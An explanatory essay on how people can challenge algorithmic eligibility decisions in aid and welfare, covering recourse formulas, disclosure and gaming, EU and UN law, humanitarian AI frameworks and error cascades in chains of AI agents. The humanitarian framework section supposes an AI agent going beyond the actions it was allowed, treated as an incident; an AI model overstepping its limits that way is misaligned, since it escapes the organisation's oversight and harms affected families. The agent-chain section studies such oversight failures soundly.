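Answers to this question usually start from a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to someone's data that would have led to a different decision. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had earned $5,000 more. Huang and Grote note that the method became standard after a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who hoped it would also help people contest decisions. These explanations are easy to produce because software can find the change by trying different inputs, without anyone having to work out what happens inside the model.

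Algorithmic recourse narrows the search to changes the person could actually make, and picks the cheapest. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

c = min cost(a; x), over every a in A(x) for which h(x + a) = +1

Here x is the person's data, such as income and debts, and a is a set of changes to it. A(x) contains only the changes open to this person, so it might include a second job but not a younger age. The model is h, and +1 means approval. The result, c, is the least combined effort and money with which the person could get approved.

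The formula treats a person's recorded data as correct, even when the record is wrong. Recourse, meaning advice on what a person could change to get a different decision, also suits lending better than aid. A borrower who pays off a debt becomes a safer customer, so the advice can benefit both borrower and lender. An aid programme selects people because they are poor, so the easiest way to qualify may be to become poorer or appear to be.

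### A worked example

Suppose a programme estimates how much each household spends per person each month, in dollars, and pays cash to households with an estimate below 40. Its invented proxy means test is:

estimate = 40 − (3 × people) + (14 × people with a job) + (12 if the roof is metal)

A woman lives with her mother and three children under a metal roof, and none of them has a job. Her brother, who had a job, died last year, but the register still lists him. The programme therefore counts six people and one job, calculates an estimate of 40 − 18 + 14 + 12 = 48, and refuses the family. With the right data the estimate is 40 − 15 + 0 + 12 = 37, and the family qualifies. Removing the brother takes away the 14 for his job but adds back 3, because the formula predicts higher spending per person in smaller households.

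Several changes to the record would reverse the refusal:

| Change | New estimate | Could the family act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thatched roof instead of metal | 36 | Yes, but the house would be worse |
| Three more people in the household | 39 | Only if relatives move in |
| Brother loses his job | 34 | No, he is dead |
| Register removes the brother | 37 | Yes, with proof of his death |

Recourse software would probably recommend removing the roof. This might take two days' work, and the family could sell the metal. The advice would be correct in that the family would then qualify, but following it would leave them with a leaking house because of a mistake in the register.

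To contest the record, the woman has to prove that her brother is dead, with a death certificate or perhaps a statement from a local leader. She does not have to persuade anyone that her family is poor. But she can contest the record only if the agency tells her whom it has listed. A notice that gives only her estimate of 48 and the limit of 40 would be accurate but almost useless, because it would not show her that her brother is still listed.

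She might also have grounds for contesting the rule. Suppose a charity gave her the metal roof after a storm destroyed her old one. The formula adds 12 for a metal roof because most families in the original survey who had one had bought it, which suggested that they had money. Her roof isn't evidence of that. Without the 12, her estimate would be 36 even with her brother still on the register.

This argument is harder to act on because she would need to know that the roof counted against her, prove where it came from, and reach someone with the authority to set the formula aside. If the charity gave out hundreds of roofs, the agency should change the formula for the whole district, but a single family would struggle to make that happen, so her time is best spent contesting the record.

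### What can overturn a decision?

Two papers from 2026 try to say exactly what makes a decision open to challenge. In May, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguished three decisions that ideally would all agree:

- What the facts call for: d* = y
- What the true data support: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0
- What the decision maker did: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

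Their examples are loans and accusations of cheating in exams. In an aid programme, y would be 1 if the household is poor and 0 if it is not. The agency can't observe this directly, so it relies on data. The household's true data are x, and p(x) is the real probability that a household with such data is poor. The threshold τ is how high that probability must be for the agency to pay. The agency has only the recorded data, x̃, and p̂, its model's estimate of the probability that the household is poor.

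A decision is "normatively contestable" if it differs from d*, the decision that should have been made, and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from d(x), the decision that the available data x reasonably support. If an agency refuses to help a poor family because accurate data make the family look comfortable, the refusal is normatively contestable but not epistemically contestable. The agency drew a reasonable conclusion from the data, but it still refused a family it exists to help.

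Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision maker to reverse a decision, one of which is that the data were wrong, as in the case of the dead brother. They prove that a decision is epistemically contestable if correcting the data would reverse it, assuming the model is right about people whose data are correct. An agency could reject that assumption only by doubting its own model.

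Another is "overruling evidence", a relevant fact that the model never considered, such as the donated roof. Here the record can be entirely correct, and the challenge relies on the principle that a decision should take account of all the available evidence. The individual has to explain why the extra fact matters so much.

The remaining kind, "predictive multiplicity", would be almost impossible for a family to find by itself. Analysts can usually build many models that fit the same survey equally well but give different results for particular households. Suppose 65 of 100 such models classify a family as ineligible and 35 classify it as eligible. If the family's data support paying it, 65 models are wrong, and if they don't, 35 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 35 percent chance of being wrong about this family. Many households near the cut-off would have similarly split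 results, including some that now receive aid, so a split is a better reason for human review than for automatic payment.

Counterfactual explanations are much weaker evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants and found one applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make someone a safer borrower. At least one of the two decisions looks wrong, but it could be the approval, so the inconsistency doesn't prove that the applicant deserved the loan. The example illustrates the problem but is little evidence of how often it happens. The model was only 68 percent accurate on data where approving everyone would have been right about 70 percent of the time.

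Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in their August paper. They separate the evidence needed to trigger a review from that needed to overturn a decision, and they define contestability by the first, which is easier to meet. Under their approach, the woman's statement that her brother is dead could be enough to make the agency check, and it would have to pay once she produced the certificate.

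Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has wrongly recorded a high ratio of debt to income. She would spot the mistake if the bank told her which ratio would have qualified, but the software might instead mention another change that would also have worked. Similarly, the woman would learn of the error if the agency told her that she would have qualified with nobody in work, because nobody is working, but advice about the roof would not reveal it. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply ask Aisha to check her record.

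Detecting discrimination requires more searching. A model might accept a rejected applicant only if both her race and her sex were different, so she would have to test combinations of traits. Three suspect traits give seven combinations, and ten give 1,023. An organisation that chooses which explanations to give can also leave out the embarrassing ones. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people run a limited number of their own queries on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the system.

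The two papers make different assumptions about the agency. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that it wants to follow its own principles and will correct a proven error, although they acknowledge that many real disputes are not like this. Huang and Grote treat the agency and the applicant as opponents. That assumption is safer where an agency saves money on every refusal, as in South Africa. It also means that applicants have a greater need for help from someone other than the agency.

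Neither paper tested its proposals on people. One consists of proofs and small illustrations, the other of philosophical argument. Both depend on explanations that match how the decision was made, which is harder to ensure when an AI agent writes its own reasons. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to the evidence they describe.

### When one family's success costs another its place

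When money is limited, recourse advice can also be true for each household alone but not for all of them together. Suppose the programme can pay 1,000 households and set its limit at 40 because exactly 1,000 had lower estimates. Another 100 households have metal roofs and estimates from 40 to 51, and the software tells each of them that a thatched roof would have been enough. If they all take the advice, 1,100 households have estimates below 40, but there is still only money for 1,000. The agency then has to lower the limit or cut everyone's payment by about 9 percent.

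Khotanlou and colleagues model this competition with many rejected applicants and several lenders, each with a limited number of places. They first calculate c, the cheapest change that would get each applicant accepted by each lender. They then give every possible pairing a value:

w = e^(−γc)

An easy change therefore has a higher value than a hard one, and γ sets how quickly the value falls as the required effort rises. A central planner matches applicants with lenders to maximize the total value without exceeding any lender's capacity. The researchers compare this total with an ideal in which every applicant gets the lender that requires the least effort from them.

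In the larger tests, 200 applicants competed for places with 15 simulated lenders. One test used data on credit card customers and the other used COMPAS, a dataset about US criminal defendants. There were as many places as applicants, but some lenders had far more places than others. The best possible pairing reached 84.1 percent of the ideal on the credit data and 83.2 percent on COMPAS. Moving places to the lenders whose requirements applicants could meet most easily raised both figures to 100 percent. A version that discouraged large moves reached 94.8 and 93.1 percent.

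An aid programme with a single budget can't solve its problem this way, because it has no other lender to move places from. It is like a single lender with too few places, though Khotanlou and colleagues did not study such a programme. In the model, when there are fewer places than applicants, some people miss out however the planner distributes the places.

The planner's goal also affects who misses out. Maximising the total value favours people who can qualify easily. When the researchers gave more weight to the worst-off applicants in the COMPAS data, the lowest value among people who got a place doubled, from about 0.06 to 0.12, while the total fell by only 3.4 percent. The lowest value doesn't count people who got no place, and they are the main concern in aid.

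When the number of places is fixed, successful appeals also displace people, but for a better reason. If the woman's corrected estimate of 37 puts her ahead of a household at 39, the list follows the programme's rule more closely. But when people take down their roofs, places go to those who were able to follow the advice. An agency could hold back a few places for successful appeals, so that it would not have to stop paying a family that had done nothing wrong. It should also tell applicants whether the limit can change, since a family that proves its case may otherwise expect money the programme doesn't have.

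### Does telling people the rule invite cheating?

Agencies often defend keeping a formula secret by arguing that people who know it will make themselves look eligible when they are not. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Colombia. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that households' poverty scores there began to cluster just on the eligible side of the cut-off when local officials received the formula. The pattern was stronger where mayoral elections were more competitive. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate from this research that the manipulation was worth 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

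That is a serious loss, but it came after officials learned the formula, and some of them stood to gain votes. Keeping the formula from households would not have stopped them. According to Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group, the government later began checking people's answers against 34 public and private databases. This makes lying harder, but each database is another possible source of error, so people have an even stronger need to see their own data.

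Households sometimes hide assets when aid is at stake. The Indonesian government used a census of 25 million households to target aid, and in randomly chosen provinces it added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues report in *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* that households in those provinces admitted to fewer televisions in a separate survey six months later. Björkegren and colleagues put the difference at 16 percent. The effect then faded, and television sales did not change. People seem to have guessed from the question that a television might count against them, so keeping the formula secret gave the government limited protection.

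Björkegren and colleagues measured the effect of disclosure on accuracy more directly, with 1,557 smartphone users in Kenya. Their app recorded how participants used their phones and predicted traits such as income. It offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use made them look like, for example, high earners. Only some participants received details of the formula. Disclosure reduced the accuracy of standard models by an average of 23 percent.

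The team then built a model that allowed for gaming. They had paid people to change single habits, such as sending more texts, to learn which were easy to fake, and the model gave those habits less weight. With this model, disclosure reduced accuracy by only about 8 percent. These figures probably don't carry over directly to proxy means tests, because sending extra texts is easier than replacing a roof. Phone use was also a poor guide to income from the start, explaining only about 2 percent of the variation.

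Two law professors, Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that disclosure can seriously increase gaming only if four conditions all hold:

- The formula measures what it is meant to measure imperfectly enough to leave room for gaming.
- People can change the traits that the agency discloses.
- Changing them is worth the cost.
- The change improves the score without making the person more eligible in reality.

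Proxy means tests usually meet the first condition, and the others depend on what the agency reveals. Cofone and Strandburg don't count it as gaming when someone uses disclosure to correct an error. They also point out that officials have their own reasons for secrecy, since it can hide poor work, and that an agency can show the sensitive parts of a system to an auditor instead of publishing them. The worked example suggests how this might look:

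| What the agency tells the family | How it helps a challenge | Risk of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| The data it holds on them | They see that the brother is still listed | Low if changes need proof |
| Which traits count, and in which direction | They know to explain the donated roof | Moderate, since people may hide assets |
| The exact weights and the limit | They can calculate whether an error matters | Highest, especially if officials can edit answers |

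Fear of gaming is therefore a poor reason to withhold the family's own data. Someone might falsely report that a working brother had died, but the agency can ask for evidence. Gaming is a stronger reason not to publish exact weights or let people query a model without limit. The invented formula contains only four numbers, so anyone who could enter four well-chosen households and see their estimates could work out the whole formula. A family doesn't need that much access if a reviewer corrects the record, reruns the score and tells them the result.

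### Explaining a score to someone who cannot read the notice

Researchers know little about how to explain scores to people with little schooling. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022) covered explanations in text, pictures and sound, but none of the studies it selected examined how to present them to people with low literacy. Later work may have filled this gap, but *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on medical AI in sub-Saharan Africa, still describes the main methods as designed for technical and clinical audiences. It calls for plain explanations in local languages but does not test any.

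Counterfactual explanations can leave out facts a person needs to challenge a decision, even if they are easy to say aloud and understand. Huang and Grote cite psychological research suggesting that children learn between the ages of about five and twelve to think about how the past might have gone differently. But a woman who understands that a thatched roof would have changed the result may still not know that her brother is on the register.

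Operators on the Somali phone line already take complaints from people with no formal education, but they do not have to explain a formula. Correcting a wrong record might not require explaining one either. An operator or a visiting aid worker could read out the names on the register and ask whether each person still lives in the household and has a job. The woman could answer without knowing what a proxy means test is. The operator would first have to check who was listening, because the list also contains information about other people.

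The donated roof would be harder to handle by phone. The operator would have to explain that metal roofs count against a family, ask where this one came from, and know what to do with the answer. Researchers could test both conversations by putting a known error into practice records and comparing how many people notice it when they hear the record read aloud and when they hear only the score and advice.

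## Who is obliged to answer a challenge?

A person with good evidence of a mistake still needs someone who is obliged to consider it. A welfare claimant in Europe can usually appeal to the office that refused the benefit and then go to court. Abdullahi, who lost his family's rations in Dadaab, is dealing with a Kenyan government department and a UN agency, and local courts can order only the department to act. Bismillah Bee in Telangana had little data protection law to rely on, but India has a law on food.

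### What European data law adds

European claimants' main protection is still an ordinary appeal under national law. Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has also restricted decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing a benefit normally has such an effect. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law allows it and protects the person's interests.

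When a decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22 gives the person at least the right to ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision. Welfare offices normally rely on an authorising law instead, for which the Article requires only "suitable measures". In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that these measures must include the same three rights.

The Court was ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might have no way to get an explanation, because the lender could not explain the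 score and the credit agency would not be obliged to.

The same reasoning could apply to benefits. Suppose a company scores claimants and an official approves the results. If the official almost always follows the score, the company may have made the decision in the legal sense, and the claimant could demand answers from the company too. A court would need to know how often officials depart from the score, which claimants can rarely find out for themselves.

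In February 2025 the Court ruled on what such a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that people are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

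The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. In the metal roof example, this kind of counterfactual explanation might never have revealed that the woman's dead brother was on the register. But the GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their data and to the correction of errors. The copy would show the woman that her brother was listed, so she should ask for both the explanation and the data.

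### The AI Act and its moving dates

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems include those that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* explains that these systems are classified as high-risk because the decisions can seriously affect people's livelihoods and rights. High-risk systems have to meet requirements on matters such as record-keeping and human oversight.

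The Act applies only to AI, however, and its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people. A database check like South Africa's could fall outside the Act, although its mistakes can be just as harmful. A proxy means test is harder to classify, because analysts derive its weights statistically.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must explain what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if an official had the final say. It can therefore cover decisions that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a human took part.

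But Article 86 does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may have limited practical effect for this reason. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A welfare office could probably meet the wording of Article 86 with a less helpful explanation than that.

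The EU postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the new dates. The amendment does not change Article 22 of the GDPR.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems that judge benefit eligibility | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
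| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but the effect is unclear |
| Final deadline for older high-risk systems used by public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

Article 86 is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that the right already exists because the Act lists benefit systems, and the welfare office could reply that no system counts as high-risk yet. The question is unsettled. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved has clearly moved to December 2027, so until then many claimants will not know that one was used in their case.

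If a system is already in use when the high-risk duties begin, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. By delaying the start date, the EU gave welfare offices 16 more months to install systems that, unless significantly redesigned, don't have to comply until then.

Officials had practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several member states had still not appointed the authorities meant to supervise AI systems. If the duties had started on time, some countries would have had nobody to enforce them.

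### Why these rules often stop at the camp gate

The GDPR covers the work of organisations established in the EU even when the people whose data they hold live elsewhere, so it can apply to a Danish charity's register of refugees in Kenya. The AI Act's rule on benefits is less useful there because it covers public authorities and those acting for them, and a charity handing out its own aid is usually neither.

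UN agencies are in a different position because, under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, nobody can bring the UN before a national court unless it waives its immunity. This immunity covers UNHCR, and WFP has similar protection. European data protection regulators accept that the GDPR does not override such immunities.

There are good reasons for immunity. An agency working in a war may face courts controlled by one side. Without immunity, those courts could order it to hand over a list of refugees or send its food to the government's supporters.

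In return, Section 29 of the Convention requires the UN to provide other ways to settle contract disputes and other disputes "of a private law character". A company that sells software to the UN usually has a contractual right to arbitration, but a family that loses its rations has no contract. The UN could argue that deciding who gets food is a matter of policy rather than private law.

The UN made a similar argument after the cholera epidemic in Haiti, which killed about 10,000 people. UN peacekeepers almost certainly brought the disease to the country in 2010. In 2013 the UN refused to consider compensation claims from around 5,000 victims, saying that this would mean reviewing political and policy matters. Victims then sued in the United States, where an appeals court ruled in 2016 that the UN was immune even if it had offered no other way to settle the dispute. The UN has a duty under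 Section 29, but the people this duty should protect have had no court to enforce it. A dispute over rations would probably be harder to win than the Haitian claims, because agencies have wide discretion over whom they help.

The UN's internal offices do little to fill this gap. Its tribunals hear employment disputes, and its ombudsman offices mainly serve staff. Inspectors general at UNHCR and WFP investigate misconduct, so they could look into an employee who sold places on a distribution list, but not an honest mistake that left a family without its rations.

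In countries where UNHCR decides who counts as a refugee, it offers rejected applicants a proper appeal, reviewed by an officer who did not make the first decision. In Lebanon and Kenya, agencies have also opened channels for disputing aid decisions. But an agency that runs its own channel can narrow or close it when money runs out, and the reviewers usually share an employer and a budget with the people whose decisions they check.

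### Three people, three answers

Abdullahi's best legal claim is against Kenya's Department of Refugee Services, which drew up the list of people to remove. Kenya's constitution gives everyone a right to fair administrative action, including written reasons when an official decision harms their rights. The country's 2019 data protection law also lets people ask for a new decision if the first was fully automated, though nothing suggests that his was. With a lawyer, he might get a court to order the department to correct its register. The court could not order WFP to reactivate his card or replace the rations he missed, but WFP would have little reason to keep refusing him once the register was corrected.

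India's 2023 data protection law gives people no right to contest an automated decision. But the National Food Security Act of 2013 makes subsidised food a legal entitlement and requires states to appoint district officers and a commission to handle grievances. Bismillah Bee could therefore base a claim on her right to food without proving anything about the software. South African campaigners also won in the High Court by relying on constitutional rights. Data law matters most for finding out what went wrong, and a claimant with a legal right to the benefit often doesn't need all of that information.

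The European claimant has both kinds of law, but a refugee who depends on an agency immune from lawsuits, in a country without working courts, may have neither and can only ask the agency to reconsider.

In war, governments sometimes distribute relief themselves, and international humanitarian law forbids them to discriminate when they do. Lewis and Wiheba (2026), in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, discuss a hypothetical government that checks faces at distribution sites against a database of registered people. They argue that legal responsibility stays with the humans acting for the state, however much they rely on AI. A government could not excuse a discriminatory refusal by blaming the software, but a family turned away at the site would still need someone to hear its case.

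### When the work passes to partners and vendors

A single ration can involve several organisations. WFP might supply the food, a local charity distribute it and a technology company run the register. The family deals with the charity. A local court could order the charity to act, but the charity may have no power over the register. The family usually cannot rely on the contract between WFP and the company either, because the family did not sign it.

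*A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) advises agencies to settle who must answer challenges before they buy an AI system. It recommends contracts that allow audits of the system during the contract and for a set period afterwards. The contracts would also require suppliers to keep logs detailed enough to investigate a disputed decision and to report changes to the model, and would define who is liable when an AI error harms affected people. The framework advises agencies not to buy from a supplier that refuses such terms.

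They also observe that suppliers' own appeals processes are often open only to the aid worker using the software. Good contract terms would let the agency find out what happened to a family's application and have any errors corrected, but the family would still depend on the agency to use those terms. Small charities may struggle to get such terms from a large technology company, so McElhinney and colleagues suggest that organisations negotiate together.

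### Voluntary promises

The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, a forum of the heads of UN agencies and other aid organisations, adopted commitments on accountability to the people they serve in 2011 and revised them in 2017. Its members promised to share information, involve communities and act on feedback. The Core Humanitarian Standard goes further on complaints. It commits organisations to let people report concerns safely and to address those concerns, but organisations have scored lowest on this commitment. Neither the committee's commitments nor the standard gives a household a right to a new decision.

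SAFE AI, a framework by McElhinney and colleagues, applies such commitments to AI. CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication in crises, developed it with the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory, and the British government funded it. The May 2026 version describes a right to know when automation is involved in a decision, to understand how it shapes the decision, and to contest the result, but it also states that it creates no binding obligations.

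The framework sorts uses of AI into three tiers:

| Tier | Uses of AI | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advice that is easy to reverse and does not directly influence decisions about people | A short risk assessment and a basic public record |
| 2 | Influences targeting or priorities, with human oversight | Full assessment and record, technical checks, some community involvement |
| 3 | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | All of the above, with full community involvement and probably outside specialists |

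A model that ranks families for food could fit Tier 2 or Tier 3. An agency might choose Tier 2 because an official signs the list, but a signature can mean very little, as Michigan's fraud findings showed. McElhinney and colleagues tell organisations to choose the higher tier when in doubt, and elsewhere call for full community involvement whenever AI affects eligibility or targeting. Agencies would find it harder to choose the easier tier if the table itself placed every eligibility system in Tier 3.

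The main record is the Transparency Card, which the agency publishes before the system goes live and then keeps up to date. It covers the system's purpose, data, test results and risks, how to challenge a decision, and the name and contact details of the person in charge. A frontline worker should be able to share it with a community member in an ordinary conversation. Abdullahi could learn from such a card whom to contact, which he has been unable to find out at the gate. To learn why his own card stopped working, he would also need the decision record, because the Transparency Card describes a system rather than one family's case.

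McElhinney and colleagues say an agency should pause, redesign or stop a project if affected people have no meaningful way to challenge the system or seek a remedy and the agency can't fix this. They also say complaint channels must be staffed from the first day and connected to people who can act. Repeated complaints should trigger a review of the system, and an agency that records no incidents for a long time should ask whether its reporting works. This would help in places like the quiet southern camp described earlier.

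They also want agencies to use existing complaint channels wherever possible. This saves money and spares people another hotline, but an appeal about AI may then go through the same kind of referral system that resolved 4 percent of cases in Somalia. The framework's main text does not require a reviewer from outside the team that made the decision. It also sets no deadline for answering an appeal, so an agency could publish a complete card and still leave appeals unanswered for months.

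AI agents get extra checks. Before an agent goes live, the organisation must define which actions it may take alone, set up a full log of what it does, test a way to stop it, and make someone accountable for each automated step. Staff should review its outputs and its log every month. If an agent goes beyond its limits, the organisation must treat this as an incident. These requirements are sensible, and the log and the accountable person help with appeals as well as safety.

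For now, organisations that follow the framework check and approve their own systems. McElhinney and colleagues call this a limitation and plan a second phase with an independent audit body, which would be free for organisations in the Global South. They are still consulting donors about it. Auditors could discover that an agency ignores appeals or that its model wrongly excludes widows, but they would not decide whether a particular widow should be put back on the list.

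### Binding rules, an ombudsman or better standards?

In *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, Vinck and Pham (2026) argue that aid organisations should have enforceable legal duties over how long they keep data, who can see it and how they repair harm. They also argue that no AI system should determine access to aid unless people have a meaningful appeal and a human has clear authority to reverse the result. Reviewers would need access to the system's inputs and outputs and enough training to understand its limits. Vinck and Pham consider ethical guidance weak protection when the organisations using AI hold so much more power than the people they assess.

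Their article is a short comment and does not test its claims, but the record of voluntary standards supports them. CHS Alliance found that organisations can often ignore their commitments without consequences. An agency under financial pressure can drop a voluntary appeals team more easily than a legally required one.

Defenders of voluntary standards can reply that a binding rule needs someone to enforce it. The obvious candidate is the host government, which may be the reason people fled. Compliance also costs money that could buy food, and a rule written for WFP could overwhelm a local charity with five staff. Voluntary frameworks can spread across borders without a treaty and can be revised as AI changes. The EU's experience since 2024 gives this argument some support, because it had to postpone its binding rules before the main ones took effect.

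An independent ombudsman would avoid some of these problems. British aid agencies explored the idea in the late 1990s, after criticism of the response to the Rwandan genocide. The project shifted towards self-regulation, and that work later contributed to CHS Alliance. In 2018, a British parliamentary committee called for an aid ombudsman after scandals over sexual exploitation. Neither effort produced a body that can overturn an agency's decision about who gets aid.

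The UN has accepted outside review of one of its lists, the Al-Qaida sanctions list. In 2009, after European judges objected to the lack of a fair hearing, the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson for people who want to be removed from the list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless all members of the sanctions committee disagree or one of them refers the case to the Council. The UN kept its immunity throughout. Some of the people listed were wealthy, with good lawyers and cases before powerful courts, advantages that refugees seldom have.

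The ombudsperson also received only about a hundred requests in her office's first dozen years, whereas more than 12,000 complaints followed the new food categories in Kakuma. Even so, reviewing all of those complaints at half an hour each would take 6,000 hours, or three to four people working for a year. Home visits would add considerably to that time. An ombudsman could leave most cases to local reviewers and take only those where the agency refused to correct a proven error or where a pattern suggests a faulty rule.

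Donors could introduce independent review without a treaty by making it a condition of their grants. McElhinney and colleagues already want donors to require evidence of working safeguards, and they note that the pooled funds closest to affected communities currently set no conditions on AI. The threat to withhold money has to be credible, but cutting off a food programme would harm the families it serves. A donor could instead withhold money for the software, or pay for the reviewers directly.

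A binding duty would be easiest to justify if it were narrow. It could require an agency to show people the data it holds on them, let someone outside the original team hear an appeal, and correct proven errors by a fixed date. None of this would let a court or an ombudsman set the agency's budget or priorities, the powers that agencies have the strongest reasons to protect.

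## Why is a decision by a chain of AI agents harder to challenge?

An agency can correct an error only if somebody can identify it, and that could be harder when a chain of AI agents made the decision.

There is no public record of an aid or welfare programme in which agents pass work to one another all the way to an eligibility decision. The closest example is a plan by Microsoft (2026), in which an application agent collects people's answers and documents and compares them with tax and employment records, an eligibility agent decides whether they qualify, and a prioritisation agent ranks cases for staff to review.

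Most AI agents now used in welfare work alone rather than in a chain. The US company Promise built one that reviews an application for help with energy bills in under two minutes, and agency staff then check the result. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that looks for problems in food-aid cases. States have a financial reason to go further, because a new federal law will eventually make most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more cover part of the cost of benefits. According to Propel, which makes an app for benefit recipients, states lack specific guidance on where agents fit in.

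Aid agencies seem more cautious. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026) drew on 70 interviews for the digital rights group Access Now. It found that agencies preferred single-task tools and were lukewarm about systems that would have to connect many of their databases and departments.

The claim that decisions by agent chains would be harder to challenge is an inference, mostly from experiments in which agents did tasks other than allocation, such as answering research questions or writing financial reports.

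### One missing sentence

Suppose a programme can pay 1,000 households. An applicant, Mariam, tells an AI interviewer that her husband went to the capital to work and sent money home, but lost his job in March and has sent nothing since. Six agents then handle her case.

| Agent | What it does with Mariam's case |
|---|---|
| Intake | Summarises the interview as "Husband works in the capital and sends money home" |
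| Record matching | Finds mobile money transfers from him up to February and marks the income as confirmed |
| Scoring | Counts the transfers as monthly income and rates her need at 46 out of 100 instead of 71 |
| Ranking | Places her 1,310th, when there is money for 1,000 |
| Fraud detection | Sees that she wrote "none" under income on her form and flags possible concealment |
| Notice | Tells her that the income she declared does not match the agency's records |

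Only the intake agent clearly made a mistake. The matching agent might have noticed that the transfers stopped in February, but nothing in the summary suggested it should check. The other agents acted sensibly on the data they received.

Because of the notice, Mariam would look for a wrong figure in the agency's records, and she would not find one, because the transfers did happen. If she phoned, the operator would see a summary, a confirmed income and a fraud flag. These would look like three separate pieces of evidence against her, but all three result from the intake agent leaving out one sentence.

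### How small errors multiply

The notice agent only reports the result, so five steps determine it. If each step is right 98 percent of the time, and mistakes at one step have nothing to do with mistakes at another, the chance that all five are right is:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90

About 960 out of 10,000 households would have at least one error in their case. Some of these errors would be harmless, because a household far below the cut-off gets paid even if its score is slightly off.

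In practice, the agents' errors are unlikely to be independent. If all five agents failed on the same households, 200 households would be affected, compared with 1,000 if no two agents failed on the same one. Overlapping errors therefore produce fewer wrong decisions, but those decisions look better supported because the agents agree.

Checks are also weaker when the agents tend to miss the same things. Suppose the intake agent leaves out an important fact in 200 of the 10,000 cases, and the agency adds a checking agent that misses 2 percent of such omissions. If the two agents' errors are unrelated, the checking agent will miss about four of the 200. If both agents run on the same model and treat the same kind of detail as unimportant, it could miss all 200.

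### Later agents build on the mistake

An error also becomes harder to see as agents work on it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent took figures from company filings, an analyst agent calculated changes, a writer agent turned them into prose, and a reviewer agent checked the prose for consistency without access to the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher agent's output and let the other agents continue.

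They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to look for suspicious claims without access to the filings. It spotted 72.0 percent of the planted errors in the researcher agent's output but only 50.9 percent in the final report. In one example, a false cost figure of $71.2 billion became an 8.3 percent increase, and then a paragraph about "significant cost headwinds". The reviewer agent could approve this paragraph because the paragraph was internally consistent. Similarly, "sends money home" in Mariam's case becomes a confirmed income, then a score, then a suspicion of fraud.

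In another version of the chain, Singh and Pawar checked the numbers against the source data at each of the three handovers. Individually, the checks caught 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 percent of the errors. Together they would have caught 89 percent if they had failed independently. They caught 76.9 percent, barely more than the first check alone, because all three used the same matching method and mostly caught the same errors.

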